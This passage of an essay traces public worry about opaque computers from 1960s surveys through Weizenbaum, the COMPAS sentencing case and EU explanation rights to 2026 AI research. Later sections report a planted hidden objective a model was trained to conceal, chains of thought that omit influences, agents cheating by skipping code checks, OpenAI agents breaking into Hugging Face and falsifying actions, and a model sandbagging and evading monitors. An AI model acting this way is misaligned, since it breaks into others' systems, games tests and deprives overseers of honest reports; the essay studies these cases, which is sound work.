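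Lee thought the uneasy people had misunderstood computers. They believed that a computer could solve any problem, was always right, and acted by itself as a kind of superbrain. Few of them knew what a programmer did. He called their view false, and dangerous because it led people to regard the machine as "all powerful, as incomprehensible, and as independent of man's will". His employer sold computers and would naturally have preferred the public to think of them as tools. He was right that the computers of 1963 were neither all-powerful nor independent. Within a few months, however, a leading computer scientist wrote that some programs were becoming incomprehensible.

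Lee expected familiarity to help. Among college-educated people without technical training, those who came across computers indirectly, through work or acquaintances, were less uneasy than those who didn't. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had studied about 60 users of Project MAC, a shared computer system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and found hardly any who treated the machine as a person or felt anxious about it. He thought the public's unease was a passing phase. But people who dislike computers may avoid jobs that involve them, so neither finding proves that contact reduces unease. Lee doubted that familiarity would help once ordinary people began conversing with programs that adapted to them.

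### Numbers, files and jobs

By 1971 more people had received a computer-generated bill. That year *Time* magazine and AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, sponsored a survey on computers in society. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) compares some of the 1971 survey's results with those of a survey that Ahl's magazine, *Creative Computing*, ran in 1975.

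| Statement or use | 1971, agreed or approved | 1975, agreed or approved |
|---|---|---|
| A person cannot escape the influence of computers | About 92% | 92% of adults |
| Computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number | 54% | 37% of adults |
| Using computers to store and check credit records | 75% | 64% |

People could have said the same of electricity, so the first figure is less alarming than it sounds. The second is a more definite complaint, about how organisations treat people. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) reports the results of what was probably the same national survey, and its title is a fair summary of the mood.

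Ahl takes the drop from 54 to 37 percent as a sign of growing optimism. But his survey was much less representative. About a third of its 843 respondents in the United States and Germany had training or experience in computing. If a third of the adults had such experience and only one in ten of them agreed with the statement, about half of the other adults must have agreed for the total to reach 37 percent. In that case, opinion among people without such experience would hardly have changed since 1971. The fall in support for computerised credit records is harder to explain this way, since people who work with computers would presumably be more comfortable with such records.

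In 1975, about 70 percent of the adults surveyed thought that computers would make up for the jobs they eliminated, and 13 percent disagreed. Ahl still writes of "a substantial fear" of unemployment, because 71 percent agreed that computers would replace low-skill jobs and create jobs needing special training. But people could have agreed with that statement while thinking of either the lost jobs or the new ones, so their agreement doesn't show that they feared unemployment. Creative Computing also found many people confused about whether machines or people caused computer mistakes. A quarter of the adults thought computers were beyond the understanding of the typical person.

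Worry about records lasted longer. *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping*, a chapter of a 1973 American government report, starts with Justice Louis Brandeis's 1928 warning that people should guard their liberty most carefully when the government's purposes are beneficent. The warning also fits Underhill's experience with the humanoids. By 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*, 60 percent of Americans thought computers had improved life, slightly more than half thought they threatened privacy, and 80 percent thought they made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. The Australians in the later survey worried about losing their jobs, dehumanisation and the control computers could have over their lives.

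This evidence doesn't show that people feared errors, lost jobs and secret files more than a machine with a hidden goal, because the pollsters didn't ask about hidden goals. Lee's evidence puts fear of the thinking machine ahead of fear of unemployment in 1963. But the later complaints are mostly about what somebody else will do with a computer. A man refused a bank loan, for example, may not know what is in his file, but he knows that the bank wants to be repaid. Such complaints are closer to the Reverend Mother's account of the Jihad, with its "men with machines", than to anything Wheat says about the tower.

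### Who built the thinking machine?

The people who told Lee's interviewers that computers could think may have got the idea from their reading, since much had been published on the subject. In *Thinking machines*, Miller (1966) complained that dozens of articles and books with titles like "Minds and Machines" were appearing daily. The computer scientist C. Dianne Martin argued in 1993 that journalists had misled the public with talk of giant brains while scientists tried to correct them, but Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore disagree in *Imagining the thinking machine*.

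One study looked at articles on artificial intelligence and related subjects in *Scientific American* and the *New Scientist*, two magazines to which researchers themselves contributed. It took 1,240 articles from the index of the first and about 600 from the second, examined roughly 100 from each closely, and found three recurring habits. Writers borrowed words from the study of people and animals. In 1971, for example, the *New Scientist* announced that a Japanese robot had "real feeling", when it could detect objects by touch. Writers also treated present failures as future successes. One was confident in 1964 that a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of a city within twenty years. Finally, writers argued about whether any of this was possible. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that an electronic brain as complex as a human one would need a skyscraper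 to house it, the power of Niagara to run it and all the water of the falls to cool it.

This is good evidence that scientists helped to spread the idea. It is weaker evidence against Martin, who drew on newspapers and opinion polls, because the readers of these two magazines were largely scientists and engineers. Journalists may have exaggerated as much as she said, even if scientists exaggerated too.

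In *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, Ballatore and Natale (2023) also disagree with Martin about the idea's decline. She thought it lost credibility in the early 1970s, as computers reached ordinary workplaces. They accept that sponsors cut their funding after 1974 because researchers had produced little beyond prototypes, but they think these failures helped to keep the idea alive, just as its critics did. Their argument has some merit, but if successes, failures, believers and critics all sustain the idea, it is hard to think of what would count as evidence of its decline.

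### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, gave people the kind of conversation Lee had wondered about. His program ELIZA, described in 1966, ran on Project MAC, the system whose users had seemed so sensible to Neisser. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning a person's sentences back into questions. If someone typed that she was unhappy, it might ask how long she had been unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought such a program might treat patients. Their reaction disturbed him and led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

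ELIZA was simple, and anyone with the listing could see how it produced a reply. Weizenbaum's chapter "Incomprehensible Programs" dealt with much larger systems, which teams of programmers built over many years, adding a patch whenever something went wrong. By the time an organisation came to depend on such a system, most of the original programmers had left, and no person or small group could understand it. Weizenbaum quoted Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people might understand their machines too late, and said that this had already happened. Wiener had been thinking mainly of machines that were too fast or that learned, but the programs Weizenbaum described could become incomprehensible through staff turnover and poor documentation alone.

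He concluded that nobody could know the rules such a system used to reach its decisions, and that nobody could safely alter them, because a change might wreck the whole system.

An invented example shows how this could happen. In 1968, in response to a fraud in one city, a programmer at a credit company adds a rule that flags anyone who has moved house twice in a year. He leaves in 1970. Another programmer notices that the flag identifies people with new addresses and uses it to decide where to send bills. In 1975 the company refuses credit to a nurse who has changed hospitals twice, and the clerk can tell her only that the computer turned her down. The manager eventually finds the rule and deletes it, but several thousand bills then go to the wrong houses, so he puts it back.

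The company's purpose is plain throughout, and the clerk knows nothing that it is hiding from the nurse. Her case is one of opacity. But the rule itself has become a small version of Wheat's machine. Somebody could once have explained its purpose in a sentence, but he has gone and left no record. Forster's Machine and Jakobsson's print shop had lost their experts in much the same way.

Weizenbaum's colleague Marvin Minsky had already described this kind of program in a 1967 essay. Minsky wrote that as programmers add fixes they only partly understand, they lose the ability to predict the program and begin to watch it as they might watch another person. He used this to attack Arthur Samuel's claim, made against Wiener, that a machine does only what its programmer tells it to do. "There isn't any one programmer," Minsky wrote. He was defending the idea that a program could surprise its makers,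 and he was fairly cheerful about it. Weizenbaum quoted him at length but found the same facts alarming, because governments and companies were already obeying such programs.

His examples of obedience came from the Vietnam War. Officers who had no idea what went on inside their computers used them to choose which hamlets to bomb. When the United States secretly bombed Cambodia, the Pentagon's computers turned true reports of the raids into false ones. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later complained that the military had become "slaves to these damned computers".

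The hamlets support Weizenbaum's argument better than the false reports do. Somebody ordered the deception over Cambodia and somebody programmed it, so at least a few people understood the program and used it to mislead the rest. That case is closer to HAL's, since HAL also had orders to hide a mission. Moorer's remark does show how readily an official will blame a computer for what people have done, a habit Samuel detested too. Weizenbaum didn't measure how many large systems had become incomprehensible to the people running them, so his readers had to rely largely on his experience and Minsky's.

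### The replies

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book" and called it "moralistic and incoherent". He was frightened by Weizenbaum's view that scientists should refuse to do certain research because it was obscene. McCarthy thought the word so vague that officials could use it to stop almost anything. This is a reasonable objection to the book's moral programme, but it does not help the nurse learn why the company refused her.

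Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, had already offered a more practical answer in his 1972 lecture "The Humble Programmer". He argued that programmers should respect the limits of the human mind and write only "intellectually manageable" programs. They should build a program from parts small enough to reason about, and work out why it was correct while they wrote it, because testing could reveal errors but never prove that none remained. On this view, an incomprehensible program is badly made even if it works.

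Dijkstra's method would have prevented the muddle over the nurse's address if the company had used it from the start. It was little help to an organisation with ten years of patches it could not discard. It also doesn't fully cover programs that learn. Samuel could have written his draughts program to Dijkstra's standards and still not have foreseen the weights it would arrive at.

### Winner and the unfinished creature

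Weizenbaum blamed people for giving up decisions they should have kept. Others, such as the French writer Jacques Ellul, believed that technology had gained its own momentum and nobody could direct it any longer. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner asked which was true. He took seriously the feeling that things were out of control. He thought people had stopped paying attention and large technical systems then made it hard for them to start again, but he did not conclude that machines had developed wills.

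He called part of the difficulty "reverse adaptation", meaning that people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. An organisation that has built a great capacity looks for a mission that will use it, and may try to influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate its work. After a few years, the people in charge may sincerely want whatever the system is good at producing. If an outsider asks what the system is for, the answer may not be the reason anyone built it.

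Winner's last chapter returns to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. He observes that Victor Frankenstein runs away from his creature on the night it comes to life and makes no provision for it. This neglect leads to the disaster, since the creature at first wants company. The Being Machine made a similar accusation against its makers. But its makers wanted to hand over their responsibility, while the engineers and citizens Winner describes mostly forget that they have any. He thought they could still take it back.

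He suggested that people might disconnect or take apart some of their technical systems for a time, to find out what they depended on and which of their needs the systems had created. He called this a kind of Luddism, after the English workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, but its purpose was to gain knowledge. Wheat's mob also took a machine apart, but learned nothing because nobody studied it. The experiment is safest with things that people can do without for a while, such as a television set. O'Neill's neighbours in "Autofac" found out how much they relied on the factories only after the deliveries had stopped. When the President tried disconnecting Colossus from Guardian, it launched a missile.

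## Public worry about systems nobody can explain, 2015 to 2026

By 2015 companies were using computers to score borrowers, rank search results and sort job applicants, and most of the people they judged could not see how. Langdon Winner's experiment of unplugging a machine to find out who depends on it doesn't work well with a credit score, because a person who refuses to have one may find it hard to borrow.

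Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, used "black box" in two senses in his 2015 book *The Black Box Society*. An aircraft's black box records what happens on board, and Ashby's black box shows an observer only its inputs and outputs. Pasquale thought both senses now applied, because companies recorded people's lives in detail and would not say what they did with the records. *Interventions with Data* (2018) summarises him as saying that the people affected by these systems, and sometimes even their creators, cannot examine them. But Pasquale was mainly concerned with owners who prevented scrutiny through trade secrecy, confidentiality agreements and deliberately complicated paperwork. He wanted the law to make them open their systems to inspection, at least by regulators.

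In "How the Machine 'Thinks'" (2016), Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described three kinds of opacity. A company or government may keep its method secret. People may lack the technical knowledge to understand a method that is public. And a program that has learned from a huge number of examples may be too large and too unlike human reasoning for even a specialist to follow.

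Burrell gave the example of a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. A person telling an 8 from a 3 might look for closed loops. The network did not divide the task into steps like that, although anyone could print out all its numbers. Burrell also listed the words that a spam filter weighted most heavily, including "our" and "click". The list gives some idea of what the filter responds to, but it doesn't explain why the filter marked a particular message as spam, because that depends on many small weights added together.

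### Eric Loomis and the secret score

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and no contest to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a questionnaire and a criminal record to estimate how likely someone is to offend again. The report rated Loomis a high risk, which the judge mentioned when sentencing him to six years in prison.

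Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Eric L. Loomis* in July 2016. One issue was whether the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process because its owner's secrecy kept him from challenging it. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that the owner, Northpointe, would not reveal the details of its algorithm.

Loomis could check that the facts about him were right, but he couldn't find out how much each one counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program adds three points for each previous arrest and one point for each year a man is under thirty. A 26-year-old with four arrests gets 12 points for the arrests and 4 for his age, a total of 16. If the program instead adds one point per arrest and three per year under thirty, he still scores 16, but three quarters of the total comes from his age. He might have a good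 argument that being young shouldn't lengthen his sentence, but he can't tell from the score whether he needs to make it.

The court allowed judges to use COMPAS, but Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that it did so "by circumscribing its use". Officials now had to attach several cautions to the scores. One of them, which CloudNine, a legal technology company, quotes on its blog, is that secrecy has prevented disclosure of how the program weighs its factors. A judge who reads this caution still doesn't know the weights. CloudNine also writes that Loomis got six years because of his score, but the trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without it.

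Lack of technical knowledge was also a problem, and a published formula would have been of little use to a court that had nobody to explain it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the ruling but wanted judges who consider such scores to put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. She also wrote that her court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers, and the majority had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

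Burrell's problem of scale hardly arises in Loomis's case, where most of the opacity was a business decision. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS on the records of some seven thousand defendants in Florida. It was right about 65 percent of the time, while a simple rule that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time. A judge could have had predictions just as good from a rule that Loomis could work out on paper, though this doesn't show that COMPAS itself is simple.

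The purpose of COMPAS was clear, unlike that of the Being Machine. Its makers had designed it mainly to help officials decide on treatment and supervision, not the length of a sentence. The court also noted, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that nobody had calibrated it for Wisconsin's population, and that studies had raised concerns about how its risk factors correlate with race. The court let officials keep using it, with a warning, four decades after Joseph Weizenbaum had worried in 1976 about officials obeying programs they did not understand.

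### What European law gives people

Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided that it did. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check had found the customer a poor risk.

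The court held that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the check had used and how, in terms an ordinary person could follow. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how the result would have changed if the data had been different, such as "with two more years at the same address, you would have passed". A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a court or a regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. The ruling deals with Burrell's first two problems better than the Wisconsin cautions do.

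Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, someone seriously harmed by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in it. This right can apply even when a human makes the final decision. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields in which systems may count as high-risk.

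It is less clear when this right begins. In 2026 an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed rules are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whatever the new law did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, people therefore have the right now. But the article that defines a high-risk system is in the postponed part, so an employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. Until somebody settles this, a rejected applicant who wants reasons may do better under the 2018 law, if a computer alone made the decision.

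Both laws assume that someone can give the explanation. A lender usually can for a credit check, but the companies that build the largest AI models often can't for their own products.

### Why a trained network has no list of goals

A large language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers with random values. In training, it predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure compares the prediction with the real text and changes every number slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated an enormous number of times. The developers then usually give the model tasks, have a program or a person grade its attempts, and adjust the numbers again to make highly graded behavior more likely. They choose the texts, the tasks and the grades, but they never write a goal into the model and can't find one written in its files afterwards.

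Arthur Samuel knew what each weight in his draughts program was for because he had chosen the features himself. In a language model, training produces both the features and the weights, and nobody has named the features. The features also overlap, because they share units. Suppose a network has two units and must represent three ideas: chocolate, bribery and Tuesday. It could represent chocolate as (1, 0), bribery as (−0.5, 0.87) and Tuesday as (−0.5, −0.87). A researcher who read only the first unit could not tell bribery from Tuesday, since it is −0.5 for both. Reading both units would let her tell them apart only if she already knew which combination stood for which idea.

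Interpretability researchers look for such combinations with sparse autoencoders. These search for patterns that would account for a model's activity, on the assumption that only a few of the model's many ideas are active at once. People then have to work out what each pattern means, mostly by reading the texts that activate it.

A 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", tested whether such tools could help people find a purpose that a model was concealing. Samuel Marks and his colleagues planted the purpose themselves. They first trained the model on invented documents, which claimed that the programs that grade AI models had 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The model then learned to satisfy 47 of these preferences, for example by adding chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. It later began to satisfy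 the other five, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing its graders and not just 47 habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

Four teams who didn't know the aim then had three days to find it. The three that could examine the model's insides and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. One successful approach was to find patterns that were active while the model gave a suspicious answer, then search the training data for documents that activated the same patterns. That search led to the invented documents about graders.

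The result is encouraging because the teams found the model's aim by examining it, when questioning alone was not enough. But they knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents that practically stated it. Nobody has written such documents about an aim that a model picks up by accident. The experiment shows that people can sometimes recover a purpose that somebody put there, which would have encouraged anyone looking for the Prime Law under Palos. It doesn't show that they could list all of a model's aims or confirm that none are hidden.

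In other work at Anthropic that year, Jack Lindsey and his colleagues traced the steps by which a model called Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers, but they said these methods gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one successful case, the model added 36 and 59 by using one set of patterns to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that it must end in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. This explanation did not match the steps the researchers had traced, presumably because the model had learned to do arithmetic and to explain it separately.

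### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought is in more or less ordinary English, so people can read it without special tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends using it to find out why an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, has done something harmful. In one test, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code.

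The written reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer, though. In another 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers showed that it had used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That summer, several OpenAI researchers helped write a paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

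### What were the agents after?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing where it came from, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said its models were responsible, and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test's problems.

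Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. They concluded that the break-in "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than by the more obvious wish to get the answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They report that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had got by cheating.

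Someone who saw only the intrusion could not have chosen between the two accounts, because the agents would have searched much the same places whether they wanted answers or information about the scorer. Amin and Singh's agent likewise walks the same path to its square whether or not it also likes another square. The investigators could choose because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and tens of thousands of messages the agents had sent to one another.

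That was far more than they could read, so they had AI assistants do much of the reading. The assistants labeled every motive expressed in the written reasoning of 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Motive expressed | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
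| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents expressed several motives, so the gap between 97 and 89 hardly distinguishes the two most common ones. The assistants also picked a main motive for each agent. They chose the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not have time to check the labels carefully.

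The investigators had other reasons for caution. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of that model had taken part in the break-in. The model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents showed little tendency to falsify their chains of thought, so their reasoning is somewhat better evidence than the record of their actions. Even so, the investigators were less confident than they are about simpler incidents, and the agents whose reasoning they read often had no clear idea how the break-in would help them.

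In August OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It still named attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver, but added that the agents had kept going partly because of their theories about the scorer. These theories were wrong. The scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer, so the agents gained nothing from the extra effort, and an observer could not have inferred their aim from what they stood to gain.

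The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the agents had come to behave this way. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the main model and found that complex cheating had become more common and that the training had reinforced it. This may explain the behaviour, but it doesn't show what the agents ultimately wanted, if they wanted anything beyond passing. Even with millions of the agents' own words as evidence, the investigators could identify only a probable motive.

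### Astra's quieter reasoning

Eight days after those reports, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying technical document, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The document calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

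OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control what appears in its chain of thought better than Sol can. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it could sometimes get certain kinds of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. But the evasion findings came largely from tests in which people had instructed the model to evade. OpenAI had seen no sign of secret messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and in its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules.

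The qualification about instructions is fair but incomplete, because monitorability also fell in the standard tests, according to the technical document. The claim about better behaviour is harder to judge. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model misbehaves in 100 tasks and its chain of thought reveals 90 of them, so 10 go unnoticed. A newer model misbehaves in 50 tasks and its chain of thought reveals 30. The newer model behaves better and gets a third as many flags, but 20 cases go unnoticed. OpenAI's monitors read actions as well as reasoning, and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved, so the fall in flags may be entirely due to better behavior. But a model that wrote down less of its reasoning would also get fewer flags, and the count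 alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a looped Transformer, a design that can do more of its work inside the network before it writes anything. Several outside safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that this did not necessarily make Astra harder to monitor. They worried more that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to check a model that don't depend on reading its chain of thought.

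### What the public says it fears

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited. About three quarters said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a machine or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53 percent had little or no confidence that they could.

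Survey results about control of AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a Pew survey of 5,410 adults, published in April 2025, 55 percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. So did 57 percent of the AI experts Pew surveyed, which suggests that knowing how the technology works doesn't make people feel in charge of it. But some respondents may have been thinking of everyday features, such as a phone that keeps offering to write their messages. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, asked 2,000 American adults about AI that surpasses humans. It reported that 64 percent thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or thought nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who would accept such a machine with good safeguards and people who would never accept one.

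Ordinary worries score at least as high. In August 2025 Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,446 American adults. Seventy-one percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 percent that someone might use it to cause political chaos. In 1963 Robert Lee found that the idea of a thinking machine disturbed people more than the threat to jobs did. The newer surveys can't show that the order has reversed, because each used different questions and respondents. They also came before the Hugging Face incident, and questions about control and political chaos don't measure whether people suspect a machine of having hidden aims.

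### Whether these fears distract from ordinary harms

Some researchers think talk of losing control of AI is itself harmful because it draws attention away from people like Loomis. In March 2023, after thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues published a reply. They argued that the letter dwelt on imaginary minds when companies were already responsible for real harm through exploited workers, copied work and discrimination. On this view, talking about what a machine wants excuses its owner. Samuel made the same complaint about Wiener, and the Reverend Mother in *Dune* also blamed men with machines.

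The complaint is partly justified in the Hugging Face case. People discussing what the agents were trying to do can easily forget that OpenAI had set them impossible problems, with reduced safeguards, and that one of its teams had noticed some of the warning signs in May.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether fear of an AI catastrophe crowds out worry about AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. These participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information, which remained the greater concern. The experiments are good evidence about readers but provide little evidence about legislators or charities, who have limited time and money and may have to choose which dangers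 to address.

The delay to Europe's high-risk rules is a setback for job applicants and borrowers, but its supporters mainly argued that the technical standards weren't ready and that companies needed more time, not that machines might take over. In both kinds of case, the company also limits what outsiders can learn or report. The judges in Wisconsin could learn about COMPAS only what Northpointe was willing to disclose. Wijk and colleagues learned much more, but OpenAI had invited them and could remove anything from their report that wasn't already public. They say they noted every important removal.

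## Whether the stories foresaw, shaped or distorted later fears

Someone who had read "Autofac" or "The Mind Bomb" and then followed the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in might feel that science fiction writers had foreseen it. People often say such stories anticipated today's worries about AI. That claim could mean any of four things. Each needs different evidence, and all four may be partly true.

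- The stories predicted later machines. To show this, someone would have to count what the writers got wrong as well as what they got right, and show that a well-informed person of the time could not have guessed as much.
- The stories caused later fears. In that case, people who read or watched them should be more afraid than similar people who didn't, or people who worry about AI should be able to name the story that started them off.
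- The stories and the fears grew from the same scientific talk. The writers' reading, borrowed terms and friendships would then lead back to people like Wiener and Ashby.
- People picked out the stories afterwards because they happened to fit. The way to test this is to look at the stories that nobody picked.

### Hits and misses

| Feature | In the stories | In 2026 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central machine | Colossus and the Being Machine each end up in charge of everybody | Several companies run many models, often in thousands of copies | No |
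| Lost makers | Nobody alive built the Being Machine or the berserkers | The makers are alive and publish reports | No |
| A rule applied too literally | The humanoids guard people from almost everything | Agents broke into a company while trying to pass a test | Partly |
| Withheld reasons | Asimov's Machine declines to explain the steel | Models leave some influences out of their written reasoning | Partly |
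| Consciousness as the turning point | Herbert's ship's computer and his Being Machine change when they wake up | Models cheat and hack, though nobody has shown that they are conscious | No |
| No way to switch it off | The watchbirds treat the attempt as murder | Companies can still shut their models down | No |
| Fluent speech | HAL and Golem XIV talk better than most people | Any chatbot | Yes |

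That makes four misses, two partial matches and one clear match. The clear match was a safe guess, because robots had been talking on stage since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in the early 1920s.

Some of the stories match later cases only in part. Williamson's Sledge wrote his rule down and could have pointed to the word that caused the trouble. OpenAI's agents were given a task, but nobody wrote a rule into the network that made them pursue it so far, so there is no word to correct. Asimov's Machine withheld its reasons to spare people, if Susan Calvin is right, but researchers had no reason to think Claude 3.7 Sonnet was being considerate when it failed to mention the hints it had used. In Eric Loomis's case, a company, Northpointe, kept the reasons secret, which happens in few of the stories.

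The score depends on who draws up the list. An admirer of the stories could gain a point by adding makers who overlook early warnings, since one of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the signs in May. Someone less impressed could cancel that point by adding household robots that do all the cooking and driving.

### The stories nobody mentions

Anyone who looks for old stories about machines with hidden purposes will find some. If the magazines of the period printed 3,000 stories about clever machines, and each had a one in a hundred chance of resembling something in the news of 2026, about thirty would match by luck, which is enough to fill an anthology.

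Many popular fictional machines of the time were no threat. Robby the Robot, in the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956), would sooner damage himself than hurt a person, and the robot in the television series *Lost in Space* (1965–1968) regularly warned the family of danger. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) argues that even Asimov wrote mainly to excite readers about robots and to reassure them that science could prevent a catastrophe. People looking for a forerunner of today's worries pass over Robby and remember "The Evitable Conflict" for its last few pages.

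People are also selective within a single work. Those who praise *2001* for HAL don't usually mention that it shows Pan Am, which went bankrupt in 1991, flying passengers to a space station.

A better test would draw stories at random from the magazines and ask judges to match them with real and made-up accounts of AI systems, without telling the judges which accounts were real. If the stories matched the made-up accounts just as well, their resemblance to the real ones would not be evidence of foresight.

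Some of the ideas were also old by the time these writers used them. Hipple quotes Hugo Gernsback, who had founded the first science fiction magazine, condemning authors in 1931 for stories in which machines became a Frankenstein monster and humanity finally destroyed all the machines. An editor was therefore already tired of something like the Butlerian Jihad more than thirty years before *Dune*.

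### The same scientific talk

For some writers, there is good evidence of a common source. Lem cited Wiener and Ashby by name, Herbert used Wiener's black and white boxes, and Clarke put Minsky and Good into his novel. Ideas also passed from fiction to the researchers who read it. Good credited science fiction with the insight that people would need to control a very intelligent machine.

Talk about thinking machines had also spread well beyond laboratories and magazines. Hipple describes a plastic toy of 1966, The Amazing Dr. Nim, which used falling marbles to play a simple game of strategy and usually won. Its 22-page manual covers the rules briefly, reaches the question of whether Dr. Nim really thinks by page six, and goes on to binary numbers, machines that learn and machines that compose music. A child who owned one could have met Turing's question without reading Turing or Asimov.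 It would therefore be hard to show that a particular story, rather than the general conversation, had made someone of that generation uneasy about computers.

A common source doesn't explain everything. "With Folded Hands" came out a year before Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and Dick's factories appeared before Wiener's bottle factory. Wiener used old tales of magic to explain the danger of getting exactly what one asked for, and a story writer could have taken the idea from the same tales.

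### Machines that people worship

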